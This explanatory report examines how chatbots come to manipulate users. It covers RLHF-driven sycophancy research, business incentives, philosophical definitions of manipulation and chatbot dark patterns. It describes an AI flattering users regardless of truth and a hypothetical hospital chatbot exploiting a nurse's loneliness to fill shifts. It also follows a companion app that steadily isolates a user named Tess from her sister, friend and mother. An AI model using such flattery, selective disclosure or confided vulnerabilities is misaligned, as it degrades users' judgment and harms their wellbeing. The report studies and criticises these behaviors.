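# Manipulation of users by conversational AI: when a chatbot's influence escalates and becomes hard to detect

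## How a chatbot's replies are shaped

A chatbot is software that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. People consult chatbots about work, homework, money, illness and marriage, and the replies influence what they believe and do. Most of that influence is welcome, but some may be manipulation, which is influence that gets around or weakens a person's judgment instead of giving it reasons.

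The two are often hard to tell apart by reading. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) imagines a nurse who has told an employer's AI platform about bad sleep, burnout and the cost of a recent divorce. The understaffed hospital offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot might answer, "You're behind on your bills, and that worry is part of what keeps you awake. One extra shift a week would clear them by spring."

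A sensible friend could have written that reply, and it is good advice if the debts really are behind the sleeplessness and the sums are right. But a system instructed to fill shifts could have written the same two sentences, bringing up the bills because the nurse was most sensitive about money and leaving out the burnout because it was a reason to turn down shifts. The nurse can't tell which happened, because only the reply is visible. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), users often mistake manipulative dialogue for ordinary helpfulness, and the manipulative turns come mixed in with useful ones.

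### What goes into a reply

The developer first trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pre-training. The model predicts the next word, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write fluently on almost any subject. The text includes sales letters, sermons, love letters and con tricks as well as encyclopedias, so it also contains methods of persuasion. The pre-trained model is still a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

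Further training on human ratings turns a language model into an assistant. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. Raters compare several replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which scores any reply by how much a rater would probably like it. The chatbot then produces replies, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot toward replies that score well. Developers usually train the chatbot to imitate example answers before starting RLHF. AI systems now supply some of the ratings as well. For Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, humans judged which replies were helpful and an AI judged which were harmless.

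A company that builds a product on the model then adds a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. The prompt can set a name and tone, rule out certain subjects, or direct the model to recommend the company's own products. On the hospital's platform, it could include a line about filling open shifts. Changing that line takes minutes and requires no retraining, and the next day a chatbot that looks the same would give the nurse different advice.

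Each time the model replies, it processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages, up to a length limit. Its third message is therefore part of the input for its thirtieth. Engineers call all the input for a reply the model's context.

A model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. Memory between sessions comes from separate software, which saves facts or summaries about the user and adds some of them to the context of later conversations. For example, if a nurse mentions a divorce in March, the software might give the model a line about it when the nurse asks about shifts in June.

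| What shapes the reply | Can the user see it? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | No | The developer, slowly and at great cost |
| Training on ratings | No, beyond what the developer publishes | The developer, with an update |
| System prompt | Normally not | The company running the product, at any time |
| Conversation so far | Yes, except for material that the software inserts | The user, by writing something else or starting afresh; the company sets how much of it the model receives |
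| Memory | In part, where the product displays saved items | The user, by deleting items where the product allows it; the company, by changing what it saves and retrieves |

Companies can change every factor in this table to some degree. Users can influence only the last two, and even then they seldom learn which saved details the chatbot used in a given answer.

### Why human ratings can reward agreement

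A rating records what the rater liked. People usually like accurate and useful answers, so training on their ratings usually works. But raters get tired, have limited time and often cannot check the facts, and when the pleasing answer is not the true one, the preference model learns from the pleasing one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, warned in 2021 that training on human judgments could produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. The next year, Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that models adjusted their answers to match views the user had stated. Sharma and colleagues follow both in using the word "sycophancy" for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. More concretely, it is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the truth. A model can be polite or admit to being unsure without endorsing a false premise, and the survey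 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators distinguish such behavior from sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the leading 2023 assistants they tested. The assistants commented more favorably on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it, and less favorably if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user answered a factual reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

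They then looked for the cause in the ratings. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of replies from one of Anthropic's public datasets on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated which features made raters choose a reply. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

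Another of their experiments used 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake and others that corrected it. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreement 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and had no internet access. The result can therefore be explained without vanity, since people who cannot check a claim will sometimes prefer a well-written falsehood.

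How much the ratings are to blame is disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded replies in three collections of human ratings and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. Preferred replies were more agreeable than rejected ones by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. The results appear to depend considerably on who rates the replies and what they think the ratings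 are for.

It is also unclear how much training magnifies a small bias of this kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, and EvalSafetyGap cites a finding by Shapira and Benade that the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparison data. When Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, but some sycophancy was present before that stage, so pre-training and the imitation of examples probably contribute. Human ratings therefore seem to be one of several causes, and one that developers can address.

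The Meta study found two other causes. Developers increasingly have a language model grade replies against written criteria, and criteria that stress supportiveness or empathy can reward agreement. In a small Llama model, such criteria produced about three points more unwarranted agreement than criteria that played those values down. The effect was modest and measured in only one model, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked values they expected to cause problems.

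Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about seven points. A conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else. Long neutral analysis slightly lowered it. The nurse's platform stores this kind of personal information, including notes on sleep and divorce.

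The same model can also judge a person more harshly when someone else is asking. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged people's posts about their own conduct with how they replied to those people. The models softened or withheld criticism in their replies, and a user who sees only the reply has no sign of the harsher judgment.

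OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that an update earlier that year had made its chatbot too agreeable. The company withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback, which can include users' ratings when a chatbot is in public use.

### What the companies earn from

Whoever trains the model and writes the system prompt decides what a good reply is, and this is usually a business. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the sources of income for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: consumer subscriptions, sales to companies, usage-based charges to developers, and advertising. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*) and just over 100 million paid subscriptions, including business accounts (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI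 Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The great majority of users therefore pay nothing.

These sources of income create different incentives. A flat monthly fee gives a company reason to keep subscribers renewing but little reason to increase the time they spend chatting, because each extra message uses computing power without bringing in more money. The company needs a chatbot that people would miss, and it can achieve that through usefulness, flattery or attachment. Charging by use rewards volume. In sales to businesses, the customer may not be the user, as when a hospital pays for a platform that its nurses use. These sales are a growing part of the industry. OpenAI said that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

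Advertising gives a company the clearest reason to hold users' attention, since longer conversations leave room for more ads. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads for American users of its free tier and of Go, its $8-a-month plan. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion on Cyber Monday but warned that this figure was extrapolated from a single peak shopping day. Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's total revenue of roughly $50 billion a year. Users who dislike the ads can pay for a higher plan or, on the free tier, accept fewer free messages.

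OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that it would label them and keep them separate, and that advertisers would not see conversations. For the test, it also kept ads away from subjects such as health and politics. The conversation does influence which ads appear, however. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system selects ads based on the context and intent of the current conversation and, for users who leave personalization on, signals from their wider use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets that intent over several turns. Users can check the label on an ad, but they have to trust that the answer above it is independent, which is one reason researchers have run tests of hidden objectives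 and paid recommendations.

"We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," OpenAI wrote in the January announcement. In an August 2025 post, it had already rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success, adding that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The same post says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because people come back to a useful product. This is reasonable, but people also return out of habit or loneliness, and a count of returning users cannot separate these reasons from usefulness.

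The January announcement ranked user trust and user experience above revenue. In December 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told staff in a memo that revenue was now the company's most important metric and that they should consider a project's effect on it before going ahead. The company was planning a stock market listing for the following year. Constantin, relaying Bloomberg's account of the memo, mentions nothing in it about how OpenAI trains its models to reply, and a company can increase revenue by selling better software. Still, the memo will probably make the January ranking harder to follow.

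### Three conditions

One slanted reply about shifts would do limited harm. The larger worry is escalation, in which an influence grows in strength, scope or stakes over successive turns or sessions, and earlier steps make later ones easier. Several lines of research suggest conditions that could enable escalation, but no settled theory connects them, and each is a hypothesis.

Users cannot see the objective, payments, instructions or tactics behind a chatbot's reply, or the picture the system has of them, so they have little to judge the reply by. The system adjusts its replies to each user, within a conversation, through stored memory or through training, and can come to repeat whatever has worked. Users have also put time, money, confidences, affection or ideas into the exchange, and would lose something by doubting it or walking away.

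## When influence counts as manipulation

Growing influence is worrying only if it is the wrong kind. If the hospital's chatbot gave the nurse better reasons each week, and the nurse agreed with it more often as a result, nobody would have cause to complain. Calling the influence manipulative requires a definition of manipulation, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s without reaching agreement.

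### Five ways to fill a shift

The chatbot could use rational persuasion by stating the pay, admitting that the rate is lower than usual, adding up the bills and mentioning that the nurse has been sleeping badly. The nurse can check and weigh these reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what people believe or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Rational persuasion can involve feelings. A warning that tired nurses make more mistakes with medication may cause some fear, but the facts justify that fear.

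Coercion instead changes the options a person has. The chatbot might say that anyone who refuses two shifts in a row will lose their regular days. If the hospital can carry out the threat and the nurse needs those days, only one acceptable choice remains. The nurse still understands the situation and could explain the decision. A chatbot has little power of its own to punish a refusal, so a threat like this usually needs an organization to enforce it.

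Deception means causing a false belief, for example if the chatbot writes that everyone else on the ward has signed up when nobody has. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, but a chatbot can also manipulate the nurse without deception, since everything it writes about the nurse's bills and sleep could be true.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term "nudge" for a way of arranging options that predictably influences people's choices without removing any option or making it much more expensive. For example, the chatbot's offer might appear with "One shift" already selected and an equally clear "No, thanks" beside it.

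Now suppose the chatbot manipulates the nurse. The nurse has written late at night about feeling useless since the divorce, and the chatbot answers that the ward is the one place where people still need them. It makes no threat, and the nurse can still accept or decline the extra shift. But the reply gives no reason to think the shift is a good idea, and it works best if the nurse is too lonely to notice that.

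El-Sayed and colleagues call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behavior, it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, and it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition requires only that these effects be likely, so an evaluator can apply it to a reply that no user has read yet, and without knowing anyone's motives. They admit that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion in practice. A fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session, and a chatbot can mix evidence and shaming just as easily.

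### Influence that the target does not notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. On this account, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being hidden.

The account fits how people react when they discover hidden influence. If the nurse took the extra shift and learned a month later that the chatbot had instructions to fill it, the nurse would probably feel manipulated, and with good reason. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account and discount the advice accordingly, but the nurse couldn't do so without knowing about the instructions.

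In *(Online) manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, but grants that it solves a puzzle. If people see an influence and go along with it willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Manipulation then seems to be a separate category only if it is hidden.

It is less clear what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists the intended result, the psychological mechanism and the way the message came about as candidates. If hiding the last were enough, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative, which is far too broad. Defenders of the account reasonably answer that people don't need to know all of this if they can rely on their assumptions. The nurse can read advice sensibly without knowing the psychology of framing,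 but does need to be right that the chatbot is giving advice and not recruiting. An influence is hidden in the relevant sense when it makes such an assumption false without the person's knowledge.

The open guilt trip best shows that manipulation need not be hidden. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, a city her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice clearly sees what he is doing, but she feels terrible and cancels. A companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, can do the same by pleading with a user who is trying to say goodbye.

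Klenk adds a case from online marketing. Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. Because of her expertise, she knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to have doubts.

Defenders reply that these people are not victims of manipulation. If Janice could not resist the pressure, her father coerced her. Otherwise, she gave in to a bad reason, as people often do. This reply is consistent, but it means telling someone who has just endured a weekend of guilt that manipulation is the wrong word for it. Klenk's further objection doesn't depend on intuitions about Janice. If manipulation must be hidden, a sly car salesman who flatters a customer's pride stops being a manipulator once the customer sees through it, even by luck, though the salesman has done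 the same thing either way. The account also encourages fighting manipulation by training its targets to be more alert, when the people using the tactics are the ones who should change. Defenders could soften the salesman problem by judging practices instead of successes, so that a tactic counts if one would expect it to slip past most people, but open guilt trips would still not count as manipulation.

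Some influences go unnoticed but are not objectionable. A chatbot may put the most useful option first, or use short sentences that make a tired reader more likely to finish. Klenk points out that much ordinary decision-making happens outside awareness and is legitimate. Counting influence as manipulation only if someone hides it on purpose excludes many of these cases, but it also requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software.

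### Causing a faulty state of mind

Robert Noggle, another philosopher, focuses on what the influence does to its target. In his early work, he argues that people manipulate others by pulling their beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should suit the situation. Klenk describes a later version in which the manipulator intends to trick the target into violating one of these norms. A revision replaces tricking with inducing a mistake, to cover pressure as well.

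This explains why the father's guilt trip is manipulative even without secrecy. A weekend in New York does not merit that much guilt. It also explains why some emotional appeals are harmless. If a user plans to skip a close friend's wedding for no good reason, and a chatbot replies that the friend will be hurt, some guilt is appropriate and the reply has helped. Fraud is clearly manipulative, since a scammer who poses by text message as a relative in trouble is trying to plant a false belief. Generative AI makes such messages cheaper to produce.

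The account needs to specify whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. Noggle's early version used the influencer's own standard. In Barnhill's example, the father sincerely believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. He thinks he is correcting her feelings, so under this standard he would not count as a manipulator. Barnhill prefers a standard based on the target's real interests, which avoids this result but requires someone else to decide what those interests are.

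Cases where the influence improves the person's state of mind are harder to classify. Suppose a man wants to drink less, and a health app secretly arranges for him to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol whenever he is likely to go out. His beliefs become more accurate and his desires more sensible. He might still feel manipulated if he later learned about this, which is hard to explain if manipulation means leading people into mistakes.

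Klenk's own objection is that Noggle's account does not readily cover tricks that nobody intended. For example, a company can set software to test several designs of a web page and automatically install whichever sells most. If the winning design contains a misleading button, customers face the same trick as they would if someone had planned it.

### Indifference to whether the influence gives reasons

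Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. An influencer acts manipulatively if they want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method of bringing this about without regard to whether it reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. The influencer is careless only about revealing reasons and, like a con artist, may plan every word, so Klenk later switched to the term "indifference."

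On Klenk's account, a manipulator may care whether good reasons exist. Parents often have excellent reasons for wanting a toddler to wear a coat, and get the coat on by turning it into a game. Klenk's definition counts this as manipulation, though it is usually acceptable. The definition is not meant to settle whether manipulation is wrong, which has to be judged separately.

Klenk illustrates a counterfactual test for manipulation with the meditation app Headspace, which sends users reminders to be mindful. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers would have dropped them had they failed to show users a reason to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers would have kept them anyway as long as people opened the app more often. For a chatbot, Klenk suggests comparing the actual reply with the one the system would have given if it had aimed to show this user the relevant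 reasons. A difference between the two may indicate indifference to whether the user sees those reasons.

This is the most useful of the three accounts for chatbots because it covers both hidden appeals and open guilt trips, and it puts the fault with whoever chose the method. But it also covers most selling, as Klenk accepts. It even covers a chatbot that adopts a cheerful tone to make a tired user feel better, since that method reveals no reasons, and calling that manipulation stretches the word. Klenk acknowledges a risk that every generative AI system will count as manipulative, which would make the definition useless for telling good products from bad ones.

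| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot lies about how many colleagues have signed up | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| A father openly guilt-trips his daughter | Not manipulative | Manipulative, unless his own standard of guilt applies | Manipulative |
| An app secretly times accurate articles to keep a man from drinking | Manipulative | Probably not | Depends on whether it chose them for the reasons they contain |
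| Software installs the misleading page that sells most | Not manipulative, if someone must hide the influence on purpose | Not manipulative, since nobody intended a mistake | Manipulative |
| A chatbot takes a cheerful tone to lift a user's mood | Not manipulative, if the tone is plain to see | Not manipulative | Manipulative on a strict reading |

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

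Most people who write about AI assume that language models have no intentions, or none that anyone can establish. If manipulation requires an intention to hide something or to cause a mistake, a chatbot can at most be a manipulator's tool. This account would cover the hospital case, where a person wrote an instruction about filling shifts, but not sycophancy, which developers did not ask for and have tried to reduce.

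Wording alone doesn't show whether a message is manipulative either, as with the advice about the nurse's bills. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which can be a manipulative guilt trip or an honest reminder. To tell the difference with a chatbot, one has to look at its training, its instructions and how it behaves when circumstances change.

Klenk treats aims as functions. A thermostat has the function of keeping a room warm without wanting anything, and a video site's "watch next" button has the function of keeping people watching. If a system uses a form of influence because of the effect it produces, and revealing reasons is not part of its function, the system works manipulatively whether or not it has a mind. In 2024, Klenk thought this applied mainly to future chatbots because existing ones could pursue no goal beyond predicting text. That view was already too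 narrow, because developers were using human ratings to train chatbots. To the extent that a model flatters because flattery was rated highly, its flattery has the function of pleasing people. But the same training gives other replies a better function, so not everything the model writes is manipulative.

Researchers can also break manipulation into parts and examine each separately. Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed four in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which El-Sayed and colleagues list as incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each involves a different kind of evidence about the nurse's chatbot.

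Incentives concern what the system or its owner gains when the nurse changes plans. Training data, instructions and contracts can show this without any theory of machine minds. Intent is harder to establish, but behavior offers some evidence. An investigator could keep the facts about the shift the same and change the nurse's weak spot from money to pride. If the chatbot then appealed to pride, it would be acting like a person who picks words for their effect. If its reply stayed the same, the mention of bills was probably just advice. Covertness depends on what the nurse knows and would be surprised to learn. Harm depends on how the nurse fares and on how long anyone waits before judging.

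Incentive, intent, concealment and harm often don't occur together. Sycophancy, for example, can have a clear incentive and be hidden from the user, even though nobody can show intent and the harm ranges from none to a ruined decision. A definition that requires all four features would miss most of a chatbot's routine influence, but one that requires only a single feature would include nearly every advertisement.

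One can also hold the company responsible without settling questions about the machine's mind. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that talking to a chatbot is like engaging with a fictional character. Users can be moved by a companion they know to be software, just as readers weep over people who never existed. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo said she didn't believe he was real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real." Her case is another reason to doubt that this kind of influence depends on deception.

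Novelists, game developers and AI companies also differ in how much control they have over their work. A novelist can't change a book once a reader has it. Game developers can patch a game after release, though players find ways around the rules. An AI company has less control over the story than a game developer, because the user writes half of it, but it sets the chatbot's initial personality and can put subjects off limits, update the product and monitor how people use it. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm even though they cannot fully control what their chatbots write. Others regard holding companies responsible as a moral panic, or as a way to blame them for young people's mental health problems.

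The argument for responsibility seems sound for harms a company could foresee, and it avoids the question of machine consciousness. But it doesn't settle whether the chatbot manipulated anyone, because a company can also be responsible for a chatbot that gives a wrong dose by mistake, which isn't manipulation. Responsibility is also often split between two companies, as it is here between the developer that trained the model to please and the hospital that wrote the line about open shifts. Dividing the blame requires knowing which of them shaped the influence, and therefore how it worked.

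### Dark patterns

Designers call some forms of manipulation "dark patterns." The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term for website features that trick people into doing things they would not otherwise do, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and twenty minutes to cancel. More generally, a dark pattern is a design choice that steers users into acting against their own interests.

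*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, identifies 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. It sorts them into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users with information, reducing autonomy to increase engagement, creating false social and emotional connection, and pushing people to spend money.

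Some of the researchers' examples are easy to recognize. When they told Meta's chatbot that they wanted to share a secret, it replied "your secret's safe with me," although company staff may be able to read such chats. Replika, a companion app, rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and it once sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid plan. The examples even include ChatGPT's reminder to take a break, which shows "Keep chatting" on a large black button and the exit option, "This was helpful," in small plain text. A user who found the reminder unhelpful but wanted to stop has no obvious button to press.

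The collection shows what is possible more than how often it happens. Joshi and colleagues drew the patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, kept those that seemed relevant, and looked for illustrations. They had no evidence that any company targets users at moments of emotional weakness, and had not seen a chatbot demand payment to preserve a user's history. A few of the illustrations are weak. In one, ChatGPT explained lab tests and then offered to help interpret the user's own results, which they count as a dark pattern. But the chatbot advised leaving out names and ID numbers, and many patients would call the offer useful.

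Joshi and colleagues judge dark patterns from the user's side, whether or not a designer intended them, because a language model can produce manipulative text that nobody planned. They add that the patterns differ between products, which suggests that companies' choices still matter. They also find that a dark pattern can work on people who know they are talking to software, which is consistent with the case of the open guilt trip.

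Some dark patterns are not manipulative. Making an account hard to delete obstructs people without affecting their judgment, and a chatbot that invents a fact may simply be wrong. A single pattern also usually has little effect by itself. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the report, told 404 Media (2026), in *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, that most of them are "small and incremental" but add up.

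### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages the person's ability to decide for themselves, regardless of the outcome.

Either can occur without the other. A chatbot might give someone sound arguments for a healthier diet, and the person might still develop an eating disorder. Conversely, the lonely nurse might take the extra shift, pay off the bills and sleep better by spring, but El-Sayed and colleagues would still find something wrong with how the chatbot brought this about. Philosophers call this kind of wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed by other considerations.

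There are practical reasons to focus on the process by which a chatbot influences people rather than on the outcome. Outcomes depend on the person: the same encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. AI companies' rules already deal mainly with outcomes, such as self-harm. People are also more likely to choose badly when they are manipulated, so reducing manipulation should prevent some bad outcomes. Focusing on process also makes clear that tailoring a message to someone is not wrong in itself. A chatbot that uses its knowledge of a nurse's burnout to give her reasons to rest is using personal information well.

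El-Sayed and colleagues also appeal to a wide consensus that the process of manipulation is itself harmful. This claim of consensus is less secure, because Klenk thinks manipulation is often permissible and reports that, in surveys by Osman and Bechlivanidis, how seriously people viewed manipulation depended on the context.

Researchers also disagree about what the process damages. Susser and colleagues consider lost money a shallower harm than damage to autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who thinks a technology reduces autonomy has to show it by empirical testing. They are right that manipulation does not automatically reduce autonomy. Janice can give in to her father one weekend and still run her own life. But the way he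 influenced her made her decision about New York worse, which is enough for a small process harm. Only evidence can show whether months of such influence would reduce her autonomy in general.

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits certain manipulative systems based on their effects as well as their methods. In the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, the system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques," with the aim or effect of distorting behavior by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm to someone. The Act became law in 2024 with the significant harm condition still in it.

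The ban probably would not cover the hospital's chatbot. The chatbot may well have distorted a decision, but one extra shift at a reduced rate is hardly a significant harm. The ban would be more likely to apply if the chatbot kept an exhausted nurse working until they collapsed. Because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, a company could not defend itself merely by denying that it aimed to distort anyone's behavior. The word "purposefully" is still hard to apply when a model has picked up a tactic in training that nobody requested. A high threshold is understandable in a ban, since a law against every process harm would cover much of ordinary advertising. But it means that an influence can be manipulative, and a fair subject for research and complaint, without being illegal.

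### The definition used from here on

In the rest of this report, manipulation means influence that works by getting around or weakening a person's judgment instead of giving them reasons. It need not be hidden, untruthful, intended or harmful in its outcome, though these features affect how bad a case is and how easy it is to detect.

This is close to an older idea, that manipulation bypasses rationality. Klenk objects that this idea leaves out charm and peer pressure, which may work on people who are still reasoning. It also covers too much, because people constantly accept what others tell them without deliberating, and are usually right to. The word "weakening" is meant to cover cases where people are still reasoning, including the father's guilt trip. Judgment here also includes sensible trust, so a patient who believes a competent doctor without checking has not had their judgment bypassed.

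The definition leaves open how much trust a chatbot deserves. A user may be right to trust it on grammar but not on whether to leave a marriage. The definition also leaves open whether a system can itself be a manipulator or only works manipulatively on behalf of the people who built and instructed it, and whether manipulating someone for their own good is ever acceptable. Philosophers also disagree on whether a failed attempt counts as manipulation. Researchers can avoid this last dispute by separately measuring how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how much those tactics change people's beliefs or actions (their efficacy).

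## What it means for manipulation to escalate

Manipulation escalates when a chatbot's influence on someone grows in strength, scope or stakes over several messages, and the earlier steps make the later ones easier. A chatbot can also manipulate someone in a single message, without escalation.

Influence grows in strength when the chatbot uses stronger tactics, such as making a user feel guilty this week after flattering them last week. Scope is the number of areas of life the influence reaches, including whose advice the user still listens to. Stakes are what the user could lose. Manipulation research often treats these as matters of degree. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by chatbots, considers a case more serious if the user is vulnerable, the action is hard to reverse, or one side has much more power. The three can grow separately. For example,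 if a chatbot uses the same flattery when the subject changes from a haircut to stopping a medicine, the stakes rise but the tactic is no stronger.

The requirement that earlier steps help later ones is harder to check. In principle, one could test it by removing the earlier step and seeing whether the later one still worked. If a guilt trip in March would have influenced the user just as much in January, the chatbot's conduct got worse, but its earlier steps did not make the guilt trip more effective.

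### Growth of other kinds

A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking may grow blunter every year as the scans get worse. The pressure rises with the stakes, but this is still repeated persuasion, because the doctor gives reasons and the patient can weigh each one. An advertisement that a person sees forty times may be manipulative, but it doesn't escalate if the advertiser asks for no more the fortieth time than the first.

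People can also come to depend on a chatbot that never manipulates them. Someone might talk to a chatbot for three hours a day even though it keeps suggesting that they call a friend. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a review, reports that people who choose to use chatbots more also tend to depend on them more, but that the evidence doesn't show whether the use causes the dependence or the reverse.

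The hardest case to classify is one in which the user drives the escalation by demanding agreement, getting it and demanding more. The chatbot may still be weakening the user's judgment, because each endorsement looks like a second opinion when it is closer to a repetition of the user's own view. An investigator needs to establish both who introduced each new step and whether the chatbot gave any reasons for going along.

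### A quarrel with a sister

Tess, a hypothetical user of a companion app, has quarreled with her sister Ruth, who says Tess leaves her to care for their mother alone. On the first evening, Tess asks the chatbot how to answer an angry message. It drafts a calm reply and suggests asking Ruth which days are hardest. This is ordinary advice, and Tess can see the reasons for it.

When Ruth answers coldly, the chatbot tells the user, "You were so generous, and she couldn't even thank you." It now offers praise instead of reasons, and it has only the user's side of the story. Anyone who defines manipulation as indifference to reasons could say it begins with this reply. Most people would call the reply comforting, or at worst sycophantic, because a loyal friend might write the same thing.

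In the second week, the app's memory software retrieves something Tess once wrote about Ruth being the favorite child. The chatbot tells Tess that Ruth is doing what she did when they were children. The influence is now stronger because it uses something Tess confided and turns an argument about chores into one about Ruth's character. Reasonable people would probably disagree most about this message. A therapist might point out the same pattern, and the pattern might be real, but the chatbot's only evidence is one sentence Tess once wrote.

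A week later, Tess mentions that her friend Omar thinks she should just phone Ruth. "Omar hasn't heard everything you've told me," the chatbot replies. This is true, but it leaves out that Omar has known both sisters for ten years. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. The scope of the chatbot's influence has grown from the quarrel to whose advice counts. A defender could say the chatbot merely stated a limit on what Omar knew, but it didn't mention that its own knowledge was also limited.

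By the fifth week, Tess is asking the app about a job offer in another city, her savings, and whether to attend her mother's seventieth birthday lunch. "You know how you'll feel afterward," it writes. "Stay in, and we can talk." The scope of its influence has grown, and the stakes are higher because she can't attend that lunch later. Tess had written that she dreaded going, so the reply may respect her wishes. But it doesn't help her weigh the lunch against the dread, and it offers the chatbot's own company as the alternative.

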